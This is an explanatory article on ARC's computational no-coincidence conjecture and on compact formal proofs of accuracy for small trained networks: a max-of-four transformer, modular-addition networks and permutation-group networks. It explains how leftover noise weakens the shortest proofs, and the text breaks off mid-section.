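For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has about a one in a million chance of an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so one expects about a million hits. The coincidence would be a circuit with no hits, which has a chance of roughly e^(−2^n), or about 1 in 10^455,000 here. ARC's suggested recipe for random circuits can produce fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so one wouldn't expect even one of them to have no hits by chance. Some circuits do have no hits for a reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

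ARC chose this property after simpler ones failed. In an early version, the property was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, so V could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. Random testing no longer works with reversible circuits, because a random input that ends in n zeros has only about a 1 in 2^n chance of showing that a circuit is unexceptional.

V may accept circuits that are not exceptional, so it is not a proof checker. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The chance that it is exceptional is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the exceptional circuits of this kind, and the only reason anyone can give for accepting them may be that the first n bits don't change. The other circuits of this kind share that feature, so V may accept them too. This is harmless, because hardly any random circuits leave those bits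 unchanged.

If V had to reject every unexceptional circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. For any puzzle whose possible solutions are n-bit strings that a circuit can check, we can build a reversible circuit that never changes its first 2n bits and flips its last n bits unless the first n bits solve the puzzle. An input that ends in n zeros keeps them exactly when it starts with a solution, so the circuit is exceptional exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If V made no mistakes, every unsolvable puzzle would therefore have a short proof that it is unsolvable.

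ARC believes both its conjecture and NP ≠ coNP. If both are true, some exceptional circuits have a short explanation that V accepts but no short proof, though again perhaps only artificial circuits.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reported that randomly chosen small exceptional circuits had very obvious structure, but this is weak evidence about large ones. ARC had also proved a similar principle for graphs with far more triangles than expected, but found that setting too simple to be informative. It acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic objected that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the computation that confirms them. ARC replied that the conjecture concerns only coincidences too improbable to expect even once among all the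 circuits, and that ordinary coincidences need no explanation.

The conjecture still seems to be open as of December 2026, and settling it could be very hard. If NP equaled coNP, the conjecture would be true, so refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and with it the more famous P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may be impossible. The Alignment Research Center expects that the usual axioms of mathematics can't rule out that some large circuit is exceptional purely by chance.

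*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, in which V wrongly accepts only a fixed fraction of the unexceptional circuits. This fraction can be as small as one likes, but the computation V needs may grow exponentially as it shrinks. The paper's author is inclined to think the original conjecture is false.

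The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly turned to building estimators for particular kinds of network. In the 2026 overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers wrote that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding the structure behind a failed estimate and correcting for it. The researcher added that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

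## How short a proof was found for a small transformer?

Complexity theory doesn't settle how short a proof about an ordinary trained network can be, so the way to find out is to look for short proofs. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone can reason about a trained network with less computation than it takes to run it on every input. They chose a network small enough to also run the brute-force proof and compare the shorter proofs with it.

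The task is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the total. The networks' average accuracy over all sequences was 0.9992. The brute-force proof was practical only for sequences of up to four numbers.

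### What the network does

A transformer reads its input as a series of tokens, which here are the four numbers. Most transformers have many layers of two kinds, but these have a single layer of one kind, attention, which combines information from different positions. It works as follows:

1. The network looks up a vector of 32 coordinates for each token and adds another vector that depends on the token's position.
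2. It compares the last token's vector with all four vectors, including its own, which gives four scores. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are four positive weights that add up to 1, and each weight is the attention that the network pays to one token.
3. It multiplies the four vectors by further matrices, averages them using these weights, and adds the last token's own vector.
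4. A final matrix converts the result into 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score wins.

Softmax is the only non-linear step. One can therefore multiply out the matrices on either side of it and describe almost the whole network with three tables of 64 rows and 64 columns, one for each path through the network:

- **Attention path:** how high each token scores, for each possible last token.
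- **Copying path:** how much attending to a given token raises or lowers each answer.
- **Direct path:** how much the last token affects each answer without passing through attention.

Two much smaller tables contain the effects of position.

Gross and colleagues studied these tables in one network, then confirmed the main patterns in all 151. The attention score hardly depends on the last token, and it rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the token being scored. After softmax, each such increase multiplies the token's attention relative to the others by e^1.24, or about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 25, 40, 38, the token 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, or 92% of the total, while 10 and 25 get almost none.

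The copying table has its largest entries on the diagonal, so attending to 40 mainly raises the score of the answer 40. This pattern fails for tokens below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such tokens. The direct path and the positions contribute little. When the researchers set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

### From an interpretation to a proof

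"Attend to the largest token and copy it" is an explanation that people can follow. Interpretability researchers usually test such an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant, for example with zeros or averages, and checking whether the network still works. Setting the position effect to zero was one such test.

A proof is a harsher test of the same kind because it must assume the most damaging values instead. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. For instance, their shorter proofs treat the effect of position on copying as if all the attention went to the most harmful position.

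Any shorter proof has to beat the baseline of running the network on some of the inputs and counting the rest as failures, which requires no understanding of the network. Checking half the inputs this way can guarantee at most 50% accuracy. Gross told Filan that he found better proofs by first setting a limit on computation, such as the cube of the number of possible tokens, and then working out which differences between inputs he could track within that limit.

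### A proof that checks only three tokens at a time

The first big saving came from what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three different tokens: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network is right on certain pure sequences, it must also be right on sequences that mix their tokens.

The reason is a fact about averages. Keep the largest and last tokens fixed, let the other two be a and b, and pick any wrong answer. For each token, let w be e raised to its attention score, and let v be how much attending to that token favors the wrong answer over the right one. Ignoring position, the copying path favors the wrong answer by

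M(a, b) = (A + wₐvₐ + w_b v_b) / (B + wₐ + w_b)

where A and B come from the largest and last tokens. For the two pure sequences, in which a or b appears twice, the amounts are

M(a, a) = (A + 2wₐvₐ) / (B + 2wₐ)

M(b, b) = (A + 2w_b v_b) / (B + 2w_b)

Adding the numerators of these two fractions gives twice the numerator of M(a, b), and adding their denominators gives twice its denominator. So M(a, b) is a weighted average of the other two and lies between them. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases. Therefore, a wrong answer that loses in both pure sequences also loses in the mixed one. For example, if the network is right on 10, 10, 40, 38 and on 25, 25, 40, 38, it is right on 10, 25, 40, 38.

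Gross and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for position, which they call the convexity of softmax. The program C also uses the worst order of the tokens before the last one, so one check covers every order. Suppose that, for a given largest token and a given last token, 30 different tokens pass the check when they appear twice. These 30 checks prove that the network is right on 900 pairs of tokens, each in three arrangements, or 2,700 sequences. If a token fails the check, the proof doesn't cover any sequence that contains it in that role, even though the network may get many of them right.

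A cruder argument that allows any attention weights adding up to 1 can guarantee only 0% accuracy, because in the worst case the largest token gets no attention. The useful version works because it keeps the connection between each token and the attention it gets.

The researchers call this the cubic proof because the number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (the number of possible tokens). It takes about 2^25 operations, or 34 million, compared with about 2^47 for brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. With the same number of operations, the baseline that uses no understanding of the model would prove an accuracy of less than 0.01%.

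This proof took very little insight. Gross told Filan that it requires knowing only that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token and that everything else is an error term.

### Getting below the cube

A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the number of combinations of three tokens is the cube of that, 125 trillion. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for sub-cubic proofs, which never loop over all these combinations. Such proofs have to bound different parts of the network separately, so they can combine worst cases that never occur in the same sequence.

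The first step uses the fact that smaller tokens get less attention. In the network studied most closely, attending fully to the largest token usually puts the right answer ahead by at least 7. A smaller token can typically add at most about 43 to a wrong answer, but this maximum shrinks as the token gets less attention. For a token one below the largest, it is about 13, which could still outweigh a lead of 7. For a token three below, it is about 1.1, and for one four below, 0.3. Once the other tokens are a few steps smaller than the largest, the proof doesn't depend on which tokens they are.

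So the proof uses a table that lists a gap g for each combination of largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5. The program C then checks that the network is right whenever all the smaller tokens are at least g below the largest. It counts the remaining sequences, about 6.9% of the total, as failures.

The straightforward way to find the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. That work doesn't add to the proof's length, though, and anyone who has the table can check it quickly.

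The second step is to limit the damage from separate worst cases. Suppose one part of the network, f, depends on the last token and the largest token, and another part, g, depends on the largest token and a third token. We want a lower bound on f + g without trying every combination of three tokens. Here is a made-up example with two choices for each token:

| | Largest token is P | Largest token is Q |
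|---|---|---|
| f, first choice of last token | 10 | 0 |
| f, second choice of last token | 11 | 3 |
| g, first choice of third token | −10 | 1 |
| g, second choice of third token | −9 | 2 |

The smallest possible total is 10 − 10 = 0. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 and −10, for a bound of −10. This takes f from the column for Q and g from the column for P, though the largest token can't be both P and Q.

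The remedy is to average f over the last token, which gives 10.5 for P and 1.5 for Q, and move this average into g. The smallest value of g plus the average is −10 + 10.5 = 0.5, and f falls at most 1.5 below its average. The bound is then 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, much closer to the truth. This method is valid for any numbers but only helps when f depends mostly on the largest token.

Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. It relies on knowing which parts of the network barely vary, and along which axis. Using this knowledge raises the average accuracy that their basic sub-cubic proof establishes from 0.349 to 0.702, and the proof still takes about 2^21 operations.

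The third step avoids multiplying out the tables for the attention and direct paths. The attention table is nearly rank-one, meaning every row is close to a multiple of a single row, as expected if attention depends on the size of the token and hardly at all on the last token. The rank-one part takes little computation, but the proof also needs a worst-case bound on the remainder, which greatly lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

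### What each proof established

In this table, v is the vocabulary size (64), d is the network's width (32) and k is the number of tokens in the sequence (4). The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues tested 102 proofs, 100 of which were sub-cubic. Those 100 combined ten ways of handling the leftover part of attention with five ways of handling the direct path, each with or without the mean+diff trick.

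| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)kd | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention approximated | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.633 | 2^13 |
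| Sub-cubic, both approximated | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^22 or less | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, both approximated with the cheapest bounds | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

A network that only copied the last token would be right on about 26% of sequences, and the proof in the bottom row barely rules out this behavior. A network that ignored one of the four tokens could be right on at most about 76% of sequences, so the cubic proof shows that a typical network here uses all four, but the sub-cubic proofs do not show this.

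At this model size, the last four proofs save almost no computation. The number of operations stays at about 2^21 or 2^22, while the proved accuracy falls from 0.702 to as little as 0.283. The advantage of these proofs is that the work for the attention and direct paths grows more slowly as the model gets larger. The most efficient bounds take work proportional to vd for these paths, which is about the number of weights involved. But the researchers found no way to avoid multiplying out the copying table, so the operation count of every proof still includes a v²d term. They suspect this is because they don't understand how the network's matrices copy 64 tokens through only 32 dimensions.

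### Longer sequences

The case for compact proofs is stronger when sequences are longer. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 64, and so the work of brute force by at least as much. The cubic proof only has to allow for more copies of the same three tokens. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to test this, most with the same vocabulary of 64.

| Tokens in the sequence | Brute force: operations | Cubic: operations | Cubic: proved accuracy | Sub-cubic: operations | Sub-cubic: proved accuracy |
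|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 0.941 | 2^22 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 0.914 | 2^23 | 0.674 |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 0.884 | 2^24 | 0.561 |

For 20 tokens, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and still guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88%. Sampling estimates put the true accuracy of these longer-sequence networks at 99% or higher. With ten tokens, doubling the vocabulary to 128 made the cubic proof about eight times as long, as expected, and lowered its average bound from 91.4% to 88.2%.

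These results show that a proof about a trained network can be exponentially shorter than brute force. Both of the shorter proofs lose some accuracy, and they lose more as the sequences get longer.

### Does understanding make proofs shorter?

To measure how much understanding goes into a proof, Gross and colleagues count its unexplained dimensions, the values that have to be looked up because the interpretation doesn't predict them. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ sequences, which leaves 64⁵, or 2³⁰, values unexplained. The cubic proof uses the three paths, so only the table entries are unexplained. The three large tables and two small ones have 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴.

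Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. The researchers call this correlation suggestive, but it is easy to overinterpret. A proof has to check every value it can't predict, so the two quantities are partly linked by definition. Most of the pattern also comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the one that approximates the attention table has about half as many unexplained dimensions as the basic one but takes slightly more operations.

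The second correlation is between bound tightness and the accuracy of the interpretation. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables, and the singular values measure the sizes of those rank-one tables. In the attention table, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next about 13. The higher the ratio between them, the more accurate the rank-one interpretation. Gross and colleagues compared this ratio with tightness across the 151 networks, using the same kind of proof to keep length roughly constant. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds.

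The trend was clearest for a proof that bounds the leftover part by its spectral norm. A straight-line fit on the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks (R² = 0.41), and raising the ratio by 100 went with a gain of about two percentage points in tightness. For longer sequences or the larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. This is moderate evidence that a more accurate interpretation gives a tighter bound, but it comes from the strategy with the clearest trend and concerns only one feature of the network.

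Across all the proofs, more understanding goes with looser bounds. Gross's team listed this as a puzzle in the slides for a talk, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024). The paper explains that the shortest proofs use the most understanding but also give the loosest bounds, because they leave out the most detail. Among proofs of one kind, a better interpretation still gives tighter bounds, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

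Proofs can also reveal something about a network. When the researchers replaced every row of the direct path's table with the average row, the bound hardly changed, which showed that the direct path barely depends on the last token. But they acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a really new insight into the network.

### How far a toy model can take the argument

The experiment is good evidence that understanding can replace computation. The same methods worked on all 151 networks and on sequences of several lengths, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. However, these networks all have the same design and do nearly the same task. The consistent results show that the proofs are reliable for this kind of network, but they are weak evidence about networks that learn something more complicated.

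Several features made the task unusually easy. The algorithm can be described in one sentence, and the whole network fits into a few small tables. The network has no normalization steps to rescale the activations. It also has no multilayer perceptrons, the layers of non-linear units that make up much of a language model and are the hardest part to cover in a compact proof.

Even for this small transformer, the proofs are weak as safety guarantees. The cubic proof shows only that the failure rate is at most 4.7%, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. A few thousand random tests would give a better estimate with less work, though without a guarantee. But the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound each case separately. Gross pointed out to Filan that this makes it possible to give more weight to worrying cases without changing the method, although the bound may become much worse. If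 the inputs often had two large tokens close together, for example, a sub-cubic proof would establish little, because it counts most of those sequences as failures.

The theorems also describe a slightly different program from the one people run, because they treat the weights and activations as exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but they left that for later. Gross also told Filan that the general arguments, Q, were still only on paper, although a proof assistant could check them.

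The researchers do not claim to know whether the approach works for large networks. They argue that this depends largely on whether anyone can work out, in enough detail and with enough confidence, what a large network is doing.

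## Why did leftover noise weaken the shortest proofs?

The basic sub-cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 70%, but the one whose bounds took the least compute guaranteed only 28%. Both proofs use the same interpretation of the same networks. They differ in how the program C handles small parts of the weights that the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call these parts structureless noise, because they look random once every recognizable pattern is removed. In their most detailed example, the attention table of the network they studied most closely, the noise has a true size of 1.85, but the bounds on it range from 5.67 to 2,732, depending on the method.

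### What remains of the attention table

The attention table, which has a row for each possible last token, is the product of four matrices:

attention table = E₁ × Q × Kᵀ × E₂ᵀ

E₁ and E₂ are 64 × 32 matrices containing the vectors for the 64 tokens, with slightly different position terms added. Q and K are 32 × 32 matrices. The superscript ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

In this network, the table's largest singular value is about 7,440 and the next is about 15, so a single rank-one table accounts for nearly all of it. A program that multiplied out the four matrices could simply read off how much remains. But the work for that grows with v²d, where v is the vocabulary size and d the network's width, and the researchers wanted a shorter proof. They therefore took out the patterns before multiplying:

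1. They removed two rank-one patterns from E₁ and two from E₂. The first pattern in E₁ is a direction that all the tokens share, and the first in E₂ is a direction that measures how large a token is. The second pattern in each is the largest one still left.
2. They removed the largest rank-one pattern from Q and from K.
3. E₁ and E₂ are now sums of three parts each, and Q and K of two, so their product expands into 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. In 35 of these, at least one factor is rank-one, which makes the whole term rank-one and cheap to compute exactly.
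4. The last term is the product of the four remainders. This is the leftover table.

Finding the patterns takes extra work, but a checker does not have to repeat it, because the split is valid no matter which patterns one subtracts.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The relevant size of the noise is therefore the largest difference between two entries in any one row of the leftover table. Its true value is 1.85. The attention score in this network rises by about 6.9 from one token to the next larger one (1.22 after the network divides all scores by √32). The noise is about a quarter of one such step, normally far too little for a smaller token to overtake a larger one.

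### Bounds from norms

Multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere gives the difference between two entries in each row. This vector has length √2, so no difference can exceed √2 times the table's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table can stretch any vector.

The leftover table's spectral norm is about 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7. A computer can find this norm from the four remainders without writing out the whole table, so the work grows with vd² instead of v²d. Multiplying the remainders' separate spectral norms (about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4) gives about 30 instead, which raises the bound to 43.

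Even a spectral norm takes too much computation for a proof whose length grows only with the number of weights. The Frobenius norm was the only faster substitute the researchers knew that holds in the worst case. The Frobenius norms of the four remainders are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732. The Frobenius norm of the leftover table itself is only about 12, so nearly all of the excess comes from bounding the four matrices separately.

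### An inequality that drops the signs

Gross and colleagues found a better method, which they call the max row-diff trick. Take any two matrices A and B. The entry of AB in row r and column i is the sum of Aᵣₖ × Bₖᵢ over all k, so the difference between two entries in row r is

(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ = sum over k of Aᵣₖ × (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

Let the range of a row be its largest entry minus its smallest. The bracket can't be larger in size than the range of row k of B. Hence

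(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ ≤ sum over k of |Aᵣₖ| × (range of row k of B)

The first line is exact, and its terms can cancel. The second line replaces each Aᵣₖ with its absolute value, so every term is nonnegative and none can cancel. Suppose a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 0). The corresponding row of AB is (0, 0), so the true difference is 0, but the bound is 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6.

In return, the program does much less computation. It calculates the range of each row of B once and uses it for every row of A. If A is 64 by 32 and B is 32 by 64, the program goes through their 4,096 entries about once each, whereas multiplying the matrices takes 131,072 multiplications.

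One of the two ways to apply this inequality to four matrices is to multiply some of them first, so that only two remain, and then use it once. This takes work that grows with vd² and gives a bound of 7.94. Removing a second pattern from Q and K lowers the bound to 5.67, which is better than the spectral norm of the multiplied-out table. Combining the inequality with the mean+diff trick gives almost the same result, 5.66, because there is hardly any shared average left to subtract.

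The other way is to use the inequality at every multiplication, working from right to left. The program then never multiplies two matrices, and its work grows only with vd, roughly the number of weights. A proof of this length is potentially the shortest one could aim for, Gross told Filan, but the bound is now 97.

This jump is about as large as we would expect from square-root cancellation. The product of four matrices involves three nested sums of 32 terms each. If all the terms in a sum were equal in size and random in sign, ignoring the signs would make the result √32, or about 5.7, times too large. Three such sums would give a factor of about 180. The actual factor is only 52 because the terms are unequal and because 1.85 is already the largest of many differences.

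| Method | Work grows with | Bound | Equivalent in steps between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | v²d | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Inequality used once, after partial multiplication | vd² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Spectral norm of the product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Product of four spectral norms | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Inequality used at every multiplication | vd | 97 | 14 |
| Product of four Frobenius norms | vd | 2,732 | 400 |

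The other networks gave similar results. Over all 151, the true difference averages 1.99 and the bound from the four Frobenius norms averages 2,670.

### The effect on proved accuracy

The program has to subtract the bound from the largest token's lead in attention. A bound of 5.67 removes less than one step of that lead, but a bound of 97 removes 14 steps, so the program can't rule out that a token 14 below the largest gets just as much attention. Only about 37% of sequences have every smaller token at least 15 below the largest. A proof that uses the bound of 97 for every last token therefore can't establish an accuracy much above 37%, however tight its other bounds are.

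The direct path needs a bound too. It is the product of only two matrices, so the inequality applies directly, and the work falls from v²d to vd. The researchers report these results for the same network:

| Leftover attention | Direct path | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality after partial multiplication | Multiplied out | 0.784 |
| Multiplied out | Inequality | 0.677 |
| Inequality after partial multiplication | Inequality | 0.635 |
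| Inequality at every multiplication | Inequality | 0.293 |

The last step, from 0.635 to 0.293, is by far the largest drop. The network, its interpretation and the noise are the same in both rows. The only change is that the program no longer multiplies any of the four remainders together.

The choice of inequality also matters. When the researchers bounded the direct path with singular values alone, the average proved accuracy was 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These probably all repeat one number four times, a case the program checks without using that bound.

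### Why deleting the noise does no harm

By the field's usual standards, the leftover table doesn't matter. Setting it to zero changes the difference between any two scores in a row by at most 1.85, so attention still goes mainly to the largest token. Gross told Filan he thought the network even does slightly better with only the rank-one part of the attention table.

A proof, by contrast, has to cover every leftover table that is consistent with what the program has computed. In the cheapest version, the program knows only the sizes of the entries in the first three remainders and the range of each row in the fourth. We can construct other matrices that match all of this information:

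1. Make every entry in the first three matrices positive.
2. In each row of the fourth matrix, rearrange the entries so that the largest is always in one particular column and the smallest always in another.

The sizes and ranges are the same, but now all the terms add up, and the largest difference really is 97. A network with this leftover table would often attend to the wrong token. So 97 is the best possible bound given only the sizes and ranges.

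The constructed matrices would have a strong common pattern, and removing the largest patterns at the start would have removed most of it. The inequality doesn't use this fact. To use it, the program would have to confirm that no large pattern remains, for instance by checking a spectral norm, which takes more computation than the shortest proof allows. Gross and colleagues say they don't understand how the matrices combine well enough to get a good bound without multiplying them.

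This is an example of the difficulty that the Alignment Research Center describes, and it is small enough to check. A typical-case estimate would be close to the true value, because random numbers of the same sizes give a largest difference of about 1.3.

### Why not just multiply the matrices?

For this network, the last multiplication takes about 131,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer, and the basic sub-cubic proof carries it out. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,000, multiplying out the attention table would take about 10 trillion multiplications. That is far more than the 200 million or so of a linear-time method, but it is practical, and far less work than running the network on every input.

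In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication, if the checker accepts a tiny chance of error. Someone supplies the claimed product, and the checker multiplies both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes 100 independent tests less than once in 10^30 attempts. Because each test takes work proportional to the number of entries, a checker could accept a partial product in linear time and get the bound of 5.67 instead of 97. The result would not strictly be a proof, but few people would mind such a small chance of error.

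In this transformer, softmax comes after all four matrices, so they can simply be multiplied together and are not a serious obstacle in themselves. They matter as a model of larger networks, where non-linear functions between the layers prevent this.

Suppose instead that a layer of 32 units sits between two matrices, and that each unit replaces negative sums with zero. A small error e in a unit's sum changes its output by s × e, where s is a number from 0 to 1. If the unit is on, s is 1 and the error passes through, while if it is off, s is 0 and the error disappears.

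Suppose 16 of the units have an error of +1, the other 16 have an error of −1, and a unit in the next layer adds up all 32 outputs. When every unit is on, the errors cancel. But an input that switches off the 16 units with negative errors leaves a total error of 16. Switching units off can stop the errors from cancelling even though no unit enlarges its own error. Ruling this out requires knowing which units can be on at the same time, and even 32 units have about 4 billion on-off patterns, each with its own product of matrices.

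Filan suggested, and Gross agreed, that this makes multiplying out basically equivalent to running the network on every input. A prover who can't go through all the patterns must fall back on absolute values at each layer. This is the method that gave 97 for the attention table, but without the option of multiplying some of the matrices first.

The excess then grows exponentially with depth. In the attention table, dropping the signs in three sums made the bound 52 times too large, or about 3.7 times per sum. At the same rate, ten layers would make it about half a million times too large. Wider layers would be worse, since the loss per sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. This is an extrapolation from one small example. A prover can often tighten the bound by dividing the inputs into groups for which many units are always on or always off, but each additional group makes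 the proof longer.

As a compromise, Filan also proposed computing a random sample of entries in the product and inferring from them that the rest are small. Gross liked the idea and said he was looking for someone to work on it, but he had not worked out how to combine the results when several paths through a network share the same matrices. Like random testing of a network's outputs, the method would miss large entries if they were rare enough.

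Besides noise, the difficulty of writing compact proofs has kept them to small networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this difficulty as the key bottleneck for larger models, and people have so far written the proofs by hand. Better automation could reduce that effort without tightening the bounds. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their example can't confirm this, because multiplying the matrices is a short way to verify that the noise there is small.

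## Do proofs of other small networks meet the same obstacle?

Two later studies, both co-written by Gross, examined small networks that, unlike the largest-of-four transformer, have a layer of non-linear units. In both, the researchers had to show that an idealised algorithm gives the right answers and then bound how far the trained network departs from it.

### Addition on a circle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and start again from 0 after 58, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The researchers fixed the attention weights, so the only non-linear step is a layer of 512 units that replace negative sums with zero. After training, the networks get all 3,481 possible inputs right. Earlier researchers had worked out the outline of the algorithm:

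1. The network places the two numbers, a and b, on a circle at the angles ka and kb. Here k is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22.
2. It averages the two points. The average lies in the direction of the halfway angle, k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite.
3. The layer of 512 units doubles this angle to k(a + b).
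4. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)) and adds up the scores for the four frequencies. The right answer wins because a cosine is largest when its angle is zero.

The earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues found out how it works. Each unit responds mainly to one frequency and has its own angle, φ. If s is the halfway angle, the unit's output is proportional to cos(s + φ), or zero when that is negative. Its effect on the score of answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ), with the angle doubled. Adding up infinitely many such units, spread evenly around the circle, would give an integral with a simple value:

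∫ from −π to π of max(0, cos(s + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. One can estimate an integral by covering the area under the curve with thin boxes, and each unit supplies one box. The box's height is the value of the curve at the unit's angle, and its width depends on the size of the unit's weights.

This explanation makes a short check possible. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so within a box the curve differs from the box's height by at most twice the distance from the unit's angle. The error from a box of width w with the angle in its middle is therefore at most w²/2. Adding up these limits gives a bound on the total error that depends only on the widths and angles, so one calculation covers every input.

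Running the layer on all 3,481 inputs takes about 230 million multiplications. Yip and colleagues wanted the amount of computation to grow only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which here total about 70,000. Gross told Filan that they roughly achieved this. For a complete proof, the program would also have to confirm, with equally little computation, that the weights match the angles and widths. The researchers left that for later.

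### Boxes that are too high and boxes that are too low

The bounds are informative but far from tight. An error of 1 in this table is as large as the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be useless.

| Frequency | True error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times too large because the method adds up the largest possible error in each box without accounting for errors that offset each other. The errors partly cancel because the boxes overestimate the area where they crowd together and underestimate it where they are sparse. Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently. Gross told Filan that he understands which points the network picks but not how they come to give such a good approximation.

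The researchers found one way to tighten the bound. The part of the curve that matters repeats every half-turn, so they could lay one half of the circle over the other and make each box half as wide. For frequency 12, this lowered the bound from about 0.86 to 0.70.

This is the same obstacle as in the largest-of-four transformer, where a short proof also has to ignore signs. But the errors here don't look like independent noise. At frequency 12, neighboring angles are 0.054 apart on average, which makes about 116 boxes. By a rough calculation, 116 boxes of equal width at random angles would typically be off by about 0.3, six times the true error, so an estimate that treated the angles as unrelated would be too pessimistic. Training seems to have coordinated the angles and widths in a way no one has yet described.

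Another small term turned out to be useful. When two points on a circle are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the center, and all the scores for that frequency are weak. Yip and colleagues found that most units also respond slightly to twice their main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score in exactly these cases. Most units get more than 96% of the variation in their input from the main frequency, so the rest could easily have been dismissed as noise.

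The explanation fits many networks but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had units whose input and output frequencies all matched. The integral was a close approximation for 295 of the 358 frequencies those 100 networks used. For those 295, the median bound was 47% of the integral's size. None of these figures is a proven accuracy, because the bound leaves out several smaller terms, including the part of the signal that bypasses the layer.

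### Combining rearrangements

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did obtain proved accuracies in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and carrying out two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to pick out the combined one. They trained 100 such networks, each with a single layer of 128 non-linear units, and all of them learned to answer essentially all 14,400 pairs correctly.

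Turning or reflecting a tetrahedron moves its four corners onto one another. In the same way, each rearrangement of five objects corresponds to a motion in four dimensions that permutes five evenly spaced points on a sphere. The main circuit in the idealised network has a unit for every ordered pair of these points, 25 in all. Each unit does the following:

1. It compares a position that depends on x and the pair's first point with a position that depends on y and the second point. It measures both along one fixed direction, the same for all units.
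2. If the difference is positive, the unit lowers the score of answers that would carry the second point onto the first, or close to it.
3. If the right answer would carry the second point onto the first, the two positions are equal and the unit outputs zero. The right answer therefore escapes the largest penalties.

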